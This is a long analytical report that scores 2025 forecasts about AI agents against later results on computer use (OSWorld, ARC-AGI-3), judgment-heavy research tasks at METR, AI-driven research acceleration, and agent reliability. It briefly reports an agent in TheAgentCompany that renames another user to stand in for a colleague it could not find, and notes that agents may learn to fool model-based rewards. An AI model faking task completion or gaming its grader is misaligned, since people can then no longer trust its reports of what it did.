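Karpathy's ten-year prediction cannot be scored before 2035. He was describing an agent fit to hire as an employee, and his later praise was for coding agents. The prediction that agents will lose track of long projects cannot be scored for work outside software either. Low profits in a vending business do not show whether the agent running it forgot its plans or made bad ones. Wiblin (2026) lists the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI.

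## The prediction that computer use would come slowly

In June 2025, Patel expected computer use to take years to become dependable. Coding agents work almost entirely in text, but most office work runs through programs made for people using a screen and mouse. In what AI companies call computer use, an agent operates these programs by receiving a screenshot, replying with an action such as a click at certain coordinates or a few keystrokes, and then receiving a new screenshot.

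### Patel's reasons and dates

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) disagreed with two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who had said on his podcast that reliable computer-use agents would arrive by the end of 2026. A user would then be able to tell an agent to "go do my taxes", and it would search through emails, shopping orders and chat messages, write to people for missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask the user about doubtful ones and submit the form.

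Patel said he would bet against that. One reason was that an agent in training might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job correctly, and images take more computation to process than text. This is the argument about scarce training signal, applied to computer use.

Another reason was the lack of a large store of recorded computer use for pretraining. Patel quoted the company Mechanize's comparison to training GPT-4 in 1980, when all the available text data would have been far too little, even with enough computing power. He granted that the shortage might not matter, because models might already have learned from text how interfaces work, RL might need little data, or models might write simple programs for themselves to practise on.

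Finally, ideas that look simple in retrospect can take a long time to get working. Training a model on problems with checkable answers sounds straightforward, yet by Patel's count it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1. It took 18 months if the preview version of o1 counts. Computer use seemed to him a much harder problem, with less data.

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He thought computer use in 2025 was at the stage language models had reached with GPT-2, and that doing the taxes would be equivalent to reaching GPT-4. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but no agent that could handle an involved, week-long project on a computer. He also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does.

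### Low first scores

When Patel wrote, the standard tests seemed to support him. On four of them, the best model initially scored 25% or less.

| Test | Example of a task | People | Best model at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (July 2023) | Plan a short drive round Pittsburgh's art museums and save the order of visits in a code repository | 78% | 14% |
| GAIA (November 2023) | Find how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website | 92% | 15% |
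| OSWorld (April 2024) | Update a bookkeeping spreadsheet with recent transactions from a folder | 72% | 12% |
| TheAgentCompany (December 2024) | Move a software team's unfinished work into its next cycle and notify the people responsible | – | 24% |

Some of the failures were strange. In TheAgentCompany, which simulates a small software firm, one agent could not find the colleague it needed on the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

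*OSWorld* (2024) is closest to what Patel had in mind, because its agents operate an ordinary desktop. It has 369 tasks in real programs, from image viewers to programming tools. A script checks the result, so an agent can't pass by describing what it would do. The *OSWorld* project page reported that the first results revealed "significant deficiencies" in models' ability to serve as computer assistants. That was a fair description of the models of 2024, but it didn't show how long the deficiencies would last.

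In March 2026, nine months after Patel's essay, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld. Future Humanism (2026) compared this with the human score of 72.4% and called GPT-5.4 the first general-purpose model to do better than people. The lead was about as large as the statistical error on a test of this size. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for the best agent system. On a separate list that Steel.dev checked on 10 October, the top score was 86.1%, for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

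### What changed

According to OSWorld, most of the early failures happened because models often could not find the right place to click and did not know how particular programs worked.

ScreenSpot-Pro tests the first weakness by asking a model to locate one item, such as a small icon, in a screenshot of professional software. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 92.7% for that model, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a task needs ten such clicks and the agent never corrects a miss, that improvement raises its chance of success from 7% to 47%. Real tasks are easier than this, because most buttons are larger and an agent can notice a miss in the next screenshot.

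Learning how programs work takes practice. In a practice environment, an agent tries a task in a copy of a program or website, a script checks the result, and the software resets everything for another attempt. A supply chain of companies now builds environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel. OSWorld has the same parts and is meant for learning as well as testing. Such environments can make up for the recordings Patel said were missing, because the agent generates its own experience.

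OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to research on pretraining, RL and alignment, and says it combined advances in computer use with "targeted training for professional environments". It does not say how many environments it used or how long the attempts were. Practice in such environments is the most plausible explanation for the rise in scores, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from practice and how much from better pretraining on images and text.

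### How much the scores prove

Some bugs in OSWorld's tasks probably made early models look worse than they were. According to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*, the team that rebuilt the benchmark in July 2025 fixed more than 300 bugs in its set of 369 tasks. But people had completed 72% of the tasks before the repairs, so most of the gap between people and models was real. The repairs also make that human score less useful as a threshold, because people might do better on the corrected tasks too.

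Leaked answers are harder to rule out. The tasks and the scripts that check them have been public since 2024, so a model's training data may include them or close imitations. A model can also become familiar with a test without memorising any answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest of abstract puzzles, describes new forms of contamination, including a case where a model used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning although its prompt had never mentioned it.

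Scaffolds can raise scores a great deal, especially for weaker models. *StateAct*, a scaffold that has an agent work from the internal state of programs before it looks at the pixels, raised the score of a model with 31 billion weights from 66.9 to 81.1 on OSWorld-Verified. The strongest models need less help. Claude Fable 5 got its 86.0% without two common aids, a machine-readable list of what is on the screen and permission to act by writing code. That is only four points below the best agent system, so most of the performance comes from the model rather than the scaffold.

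OSWorld's most serious weakness is that its tasks are short. A person typically needs a couple of minutes for one, whereas preparing taxes can take a week. *OSWorld2.0*, released in June 2026, has much longer tasks, in which an agent may have to combine several sources, handle a screen that changes while it works, or infer information it hasn't been given. With 500 steps allowed, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% when unfinished work received partial credit.

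In September OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This cannot be compared directly with 54.8%, because OpenAI used a later version of the test and only the tasks that work offline. Partial scores also give credit for unfinished tasks, so an agent that scored 72.6% could have finished anywhere from none of the tasks to 72.6% of them. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the official results had not changed since 25 June, so newer figures come from the developers.

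StateAct helped much more here than on the short tasks, raising the same small model's score from 7.6 to 43.2. A weak model that can do short tasks on its own may still need help keeping track of a long one.

### Games without instructions

Office workers sometimes have to use a program nobody has explained, and ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability in isolation. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the test, hired game designers to build hundreds of small turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. An agent has to experiment to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and apply what it has learned to harder levels. When the test appeared on 25 March 2026, people scored 100% and the best AI models scored 0.26%.

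ARC Prize still described the games as easy for people but "hard for today's AI" when it awarded the first interim prize in its 2026 contest, for entries up to 30 June. GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the games nine weeks after that deadline. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Released | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps the model's reasoning |
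|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The two scaffolds differ in what the model can remember. With the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. The other scaffold keeps the reasoning between actions and summarises old text when the conversation gets long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of these changes on GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard scaffold, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

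That is a good reason to keep the standard scores for ranking models. The higher scores are a better guide to what agents can do, because developers can use the same settings in ordinary work. Those settings supply only the model's own earlier thoughts, with no plan or knowledge of the games, so the result counts as the model's work under the scoring rule used for the other predictions.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The harness multiplied Astra's score by 1.6, but with the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan. With the standard harness, a complete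 run cost about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting, compared with $48,000 at medium, because the extra reasoning reduced the number of actions.

Smaller models depend much more on the agent built around them. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on an openly available Qwen model that ran on a single graphics processor. The agent tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard without training on the test games. By comparison, two of DeepSeek's small models scored 3% and 6% in ARC Prize's own tests that autumn. Frieder attributes the agent's performance to many design and training choices together, not to any single component.

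Leaks are less of a worry here than with OSWorld because ARC Prize tests the leading models on unpublished games. It keeps those results separate from its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where outside developers have reported perfect scores on the public demonstration games. Companies may still have trained their models on similar games, which would make the genre familiar even if each game was new.

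The result is relevant to Patel's argument because nobody had recordings of people playing the unpublished games. A model that can learn an unknown system by trying things needs fewer examples of each program it uses. Still, these games are much smaller than an accounting package, they respond immediately, and a wrong move does no damage.

### The verdict on computer use

Agents passed the human score on OSWorld within two years of the first results, so those first scores were not a lasting limit. By August 2026, the best model without extra aids was well above the human score. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.26% to nearly 100% in less than six months.

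Patel's own claims were more careful, but his point about slow training attempts has turned out partly wrong. Attempts do take time, but not enough to prevent rapid progress on tasks of a few minutes. The wait is also shrinking. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75 minutes per task and GPT-6 Astra about 40. A company that adjusts its model only after a whole batch of attempts has finished could make 19 adjustments a day at the slower speed and 36 at the faster one. These waits are tolerable because RL can bring strong gains in as few as ten adjustments, but waits of several days per attempt would not be.

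Later results also partly overturn the argument from missing data. Agents reached the human score on short desktop tasks despite the shortage of recordings, either because practice replaced the recordings or because models had learned enough from text. OSWorld 2.0 does not settle whether the shortage still slows agents on long tasks. Patel's third reason, that simple ideas take years to get working, cannot be scored because no company has revealed how long its methods for computer use took to develop. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of "years of research", which is compatible with his view.

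Patel bet against the forecast that there would be reliable agents by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away. The closest thing to a demonstration is an example on OpenAI's launch page for Astra of filling in a Form 1040, the US income tax return. Filling in the form is the last and easiest part of the job Douglas and Bricken described. Nobody has published a test of the rest, finding receipts and emailing suppliers, so the forecast cannot be judged by how well agents do taxes.

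Results on broader tests support Patel's prediction. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks with many steps. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Astra's November successor scored 5.2 points higher, or about 64.5%. Few people would let an assistant with that record file their taxes unsupervised, and Patel will probably win his bet.

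Patel's other forecasts are not yet due. His claim that no agent will manage a week-long project on a computer runs until the end of 2027. Agents could finish week-long tasks in November 2026, but those tasks came from METR's tests of AI research and development, so they don't settle the claim. The tax forecast runs until 2028, and neither outcome could refute it, because he gave it even odds.

The forecast about learning on the job runs until 2032, but OpenAI has begun to address one of the complaints behind it. Patel had found that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. OpenAI's announcement of Astra describes the same fault in earlier models. In Codex, Astra can keep notes from one context to the next and search the full text of earlier ones, which may preserve the explanation for a piece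 of code. Patel also imagined a video editor who after six months knows what the channel's audience likes. Notes and search will help less with that kind of learning, because much of the editor's knowledge may never have been in the text.

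## Judgment without quick feedback

Much skilled work is slow or hard to judge, and in 2025 several people predicted that agents would lag on it because RL improves what a developer can check quickly and easily. Patel's video editor, for example, finds out what an audience likes only after people have watched the finished videos. A researcher may need a year to learn that a project was a mistake, and two good philosophers can disagree indefinitely about whether an argument works.

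### Who made the claim

In his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, proposed that AI is easier to train on tasks whose solutions are easier to verify. A task suits training best if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, and a computer can run many checks at once. It also helps if the check tracks quality closely and can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them.

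In October, Sang and colleagues expressed doubts about rewards for open-ended research, and Ord likewise forecast narrow gains. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up in programming and mathematics, but similarly cautioned that tasks whose correctness is harder to verify may not have seen the same speed-up.

The claim combines delayed feedback with success that is a matter of judgment, and the two don't always occur together. Delay alone makes training slow and expensive, but the result can still serve as a reward, as with a clinical trial that takes years but produces a measurable result. A listener can judge a joke in seconds, but no program can check it. For tasks like that, developers have to get the reward from people, who are slow and disagree with each other, or from another model, which the agent may learn to fool.

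### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, said in an interview with Patel published on 25 November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, skill learned in other areas would do little to make up for a lack of rewards in one. Sutskever was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests yet had so little economic effect. His example was a coding model that introduces a new bug when asked to fix an old one, then brings back the old bug when the user complains about the new one.

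Sutskever put part of the blame on companies designing RL tasks with particular tests in mind, which raises scores on those tests faster than general ability. He thought that models resemble a competitive programming student who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well to have the better career.

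He was less worried about delayed feedback. Without other feedback, an agent learns nothing until it has proposed a solution, but a value function could show much earlier that it had taken a wrong path. He thought RL could do the same things without a value function, only more slowly. Poor generalisation seemed more fundamental to him, and he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

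### Designing tests for METR

A year later, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment in their new set. In one, a model designs a test of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers score the design. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

The grades had still improved. METR described the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These findings are compatible if the bar is a competent design rather than one METR would use.

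An agent can check that an evaluation runs and try it on a few models. But a useful evaluation also has to measure something that matters and be hard to cheat on, and its designers may not learn whether they succeeded until new models are tested on it months later. People also find it difficult to design good evaluations, as the hundreds of bugs in OSWorld showed.

The human failure rate matters for interpreting METR's result, because METR's researchers may well reject most of their own ideas. A model with a count of zero might also succeed occasionally. If the staff had graded 20 designs, for example, a model whose designs were useful 14% of the time would have had a 5% chance of producing no useful ones. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

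### Judging arguments

In another METR task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. The task only requires assessing what somebody else has written, so the result suggests that models' judgment is weak, not only their ability to come up with ideas. The shortfall also makes training harder, because if models rated arguments as well as people do, developers could use those ratings as a cheap reward.

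METR (2026) had used what is probably the same test, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. The test was one of five tasks METR ran over ten business days. Another was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where success is measured numerically. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

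Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concluded that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and reported that external testing was consistent with this.

METR had seen the same unevenness in other Claude models. In June, it saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task, although the model had done well on METR's hardest software tasks. In observations from 23 September, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on the speedrun. METR was unsure whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but still thought it unlikely.

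### What a measurement changes

Mythos 5.2 did well on the speedrun, which is also research. But every training run in the speedrun ends with a measured result, so a model can try a change and keep it only if the number improves. A model has no such measure when designing evaluations or rating arguments, which may be the main reason models do worse at them.

| Task | What the model decides | Feedback during the work | Result |
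|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT Speedrun | How to train a small model faster | A measured result after every run | Strong performance by Mythos 5.2 |
| Designing evaluations | What is worth measuring, and how | Whether the test runs, but not whether METR's staff would find it useful | No design judged useful |
| Rating philosophical arguments | How good an argument is | None from the argument itself | Worse than people |

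Suppose that one in ten of a model's ideas is good. If the model can measure how well each idea works, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of producing at least one good idea and identifying it. Without measurements, it has the same ideas but must rely on its own judgment to pick out the good ones. If it approves 80% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones, then out of every 100 ideas it approves 8 good ones and 27 bad ones, so only 23% of the ideas it approves are good.

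The speedrun's rules also define in advance what counts as progress. Someone designing an evaluation has to decide that themselves, and Mythos 5 had trouble with a similar decision in June. The claim about judgment therefore doesn't apply to all research. Some research is open-ended because nobody knows which experiments will work, but each experiment still produces a number. By Wei's criteria, companies can train models on such research.

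The tests are also graded differently. The speedrun has a numerical measure of success, whereas METR's staff judge designs against what they would find useful, so strict grading may explain some of the gap. A cleaner test would give models and human experts the same research task under two conditions, one with a measurement after every experiment and one with none until the end. If models depend more on feedback than people do, their performance should fall more than the experts' when measurements are withheld.

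### How much the weakness slows research

If research depended mostly on judgment that models lack, AI should have done little to speed up the companies that build it. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

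The estimated doubling is in how fast Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. Some people in the field had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index of model capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might understate what its models could do, or that the company tunes less to benchmarks than its competitors.

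METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in September that its measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. But the uncertainty is wide enough for the two to disagree about earlier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

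Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research. METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the matter.

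The redacted details about bottlenecks would be especially useful for working out how much weak judgment holds research back. Suppose that judgment takes up a share $q$ of researchers' work and AI does not speed it up at all, while the rest of the work becomes $m$ times faster. The overall speed-up is then

$$S = \frac{1}{q + (1-q)/m}$$

and however large $m$ becomes, $S$ can never exceed $1/q$. Very different values of $q$ and $m$ give the 1.8 calculated above:

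| Share of work that is judgment | Speed-up of the rest | Overall speed-up now | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 2.25 times | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 1.9 times | 1.8 times | 20 times |

In the first row, weak judgment leaves almost no room for AI to speed up research further. In the last row, it barely limits the pace yet. The model is crude, because research also depends on computing power and cheap experiments can replace some judgment. But it shows why a doubled pace, while strong evidence that weak judgment has not stopped research, is poor evidence about whether it soon will.

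*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against the first row. But Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

The measurable part of research is still getting faster. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned pilot participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Success on this task can be measured by timing the script, so the result is only weak evidence about work that requires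 judgment.

METR's main estimate has the same limitation. It measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. AI may have doubled how fast models improve at work people can check without making the models' judgment improve any faster.

### The verdict on judgment

The prediction still holds. In METR's tests of November 2026, agents lagged where success was a matter of judgment, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found a related gap on tasks its employees assign. But the evidence for this verdict is weaker than for most of the others. It comes mainly from a few tasks, and the most striking result depends on the taste of one organisation's staff. Agents are also improving, and a model that is "borderline above the bar" may be close to producing a design that METR would use. Matt Putz of METR expects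 trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

The grades for evaluation design rose within a year, so the stronger claim that agents would not improve at all without a reward a program can check looks wrong. Either some skill carried over from verifiable tasks, or companies found workable ways to reward good judgment. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot score the mechanism either. The models' strengths fit Wei's rule well, but designing evaluations may be harder than speeding up a training run, or pretraining text may contain fewer good examples of evaluation design. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train the same model on the same kind of work with and without quick checks.

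Sutskever's remark about generalisation cannot be scored either, because he gave no threshold for how badly models generalise. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against a strong reading of it, since models learned to play unpublished games by experimenting, though companies may have trained them on similar games. Models did well on verifiable tasks but less well on evaluation design, which fits his remark better, because models with a general talent for research should have done well at both. His estimate of 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person cannot be judged too optimistic before 2045, but it would prove too pessimistic if such a system arrived before late 2030.

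## Reliability on real work

Even when success is easy to check, an agent may complete a task one day and fail the same task the next. Critics expected this to keep agents from working unsupervised, however well they scored on tests. Marcus's forecast for 2025 was one version of this claim, but it was too vague to score. The claim can be scored under a stricter definition, in which an agent is fit to do a kind of work unsupervised if it completes, without help, at least 80% of the tasks people actually give it. METR uses the same threshold for its more demanding time horizon.

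### Eight successes in a row

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. It is the reverse of pass@k, for which one success is enough. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass@4 of 100%, because any four attempts include at least two successes. Its pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%.

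In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. A language model plays the customer, who might want to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent can look up and alter records but must follow the company's rules. Software then compares the final database with what it should contain, so an agent that refunds the wrong item fails even if it was polite. Yao and colleagues found that even leading models such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o's pass^8, the chance that it completes the same task in all eight of eight attempts, was below 25%.

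The meaning of such a number for an employer depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. If an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, one attempt succeeds 50% of the time. Eight attempts at the same task all succeed about 33% of the time, nearly always on the tasks that never fail. If a second agent has a 50% chance on every task, its success rate on one attempt is the same, but all eight attempts succeed only 0.4% of the time. An employer who can tell which tasks the first agent always gets right can use it for those, but the second agent isn't reliable on any task.

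Scores on τ-bench have risen since 2024. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models lists accuracy and a consistency score from 0 to 1, which is a different measure from pass^k. The table shows some of the page's results on a cleaned-up version of the airline tasks and on GAIA, the test of web research and other assistant work.

| Model | Airline: accuracy | Airline: consistency | GAIA: accuracy | GAIA: consistency |
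|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.74 | 52.5% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.78 | 79.2% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.81 | 76.2% | 0.76 |

On GAIA, accuracy rose by about 24 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while consistency barely changed. The two scales are not directly comparable, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, that consistency had improved more slowly than accuracy on several tests of agents. Flaws in the test caused some of the early failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original airline tasks, 19 points lower than on the cleaned-up ones.

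### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Agent tasks are complicated, so a failure could have many causes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on questions that most people find easy, which models answer in a single reply without tools. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

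The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but passed an average of only 86% of families. The last column of the table shows how many families each model would pass if its errors were spread evenly over all questions and attempts.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, if errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
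| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

All four models did much better than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly, because each model's errors fell repeatedly on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was the extreme case, getting 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times. Its result on a question almost never changed between tries, so asking it again, or taking a vote among several answers as MAKER does, would barely help. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

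These figures probably overstate how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it, and they dropped a family of questions if fewer than three in four people could solve the original. Individual people, working without a calculator or any other tool, still got only 91% of the remaining originals right. Nobody has measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right, so the test can't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

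Extra reasoning improved results on text much more than on images. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, the share of mathematical and rule-following families it passed rose from 55% to 98%, while the share of vision families rose only from 67% to 70%. Errors in reading images made up 73% of all wrong answers. Such errors matter more for an agent that works from screenshots than for one that writes code.

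### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The best evidence about real work is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November on how the company's researchers use agents. These are jobs that somebody wanted done, so nobody picked them because they were easy to grade. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* gives the share that agents completed without human intervention:

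| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

METR's curve can turn these percentages into rough time horizons if the two bands are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon then rises from 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The 80% result is fragile because it depends on extending the curve far below the shortest band. If the October figure for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon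 would be 24 minutes, still well under an hour.

It is unclear how much of the rise came from better agents, because researchers also changed what they delegated. Suppose staff give agents only two kinds of work, watching training runs and writing serving code, with the success rates above. If watching runs grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, overall success rises from 30% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. The mix of tasks may have shifted in a similar way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, noted that the use of agents to monitor runs increased markedly between January and August.

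Bias could also hide part of the agents' improvement. According to the September report, researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks more often. Separating tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a four-hour task from October may still be harder than a four-hour task from March. A clean comparison would require running the March agents on the October tasks.

How OpenAI counts successes adds more uncertainty. For the September report, an AI system classified the outcomes of researchers' sessions, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcomes were unclear. If unclear outcomes are more often failures, the reported success rates are too high. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

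In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours could meet this definition, because it sets no minimum success rate and allows for human direction. For the same reason, the forecast cannot be scored as a prediction about reliability.

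### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam compared figures like these with the forecasts people derive from METR's tests. He argued that those tests favour clear-cut tasks, because a program has to be able to mark the result, and so miss the messiness of ordinary work. METR has not been able to measure the longest horizons of the newest models directly, so Naam used estimates of what METR would find, based on the models' scores on an Epoch AI index of capabilities.

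This method put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the rough calculation above. When Naam matched the estimates to the models the companies were using, the gaps shrank to factors of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the *AI 2027* scenario, they were 111 and 114.

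Naam lists three objections to the comparison, one of which is that the Epoch AI index may not be the right measure. This objection has some merit. The 80% horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was a little over an hour. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double every six or seven weeks. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, the rate reported for METR's newer tasks, it would have reached around four hours, which is still about 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

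Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't check this, and Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic because, he complained, it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. But a lead for Anthropic could help explain only the larger ratios, which use the best models from any company, and not the factors of 33 and 41, which concern OpenAI's and Google's own models.

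The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for the impossible, for example because a file is missing or the idea behind the request is wrong, whereas METR's tasks are supposed to be solvable. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent could do no better than 80%, and its 80% horizon would be meaningless. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less. If 15% were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on only 59% of the others to reach 50% overall. A fairer comparison would use 50% horizons, or leave out tasks that a human colleague could not have completed.

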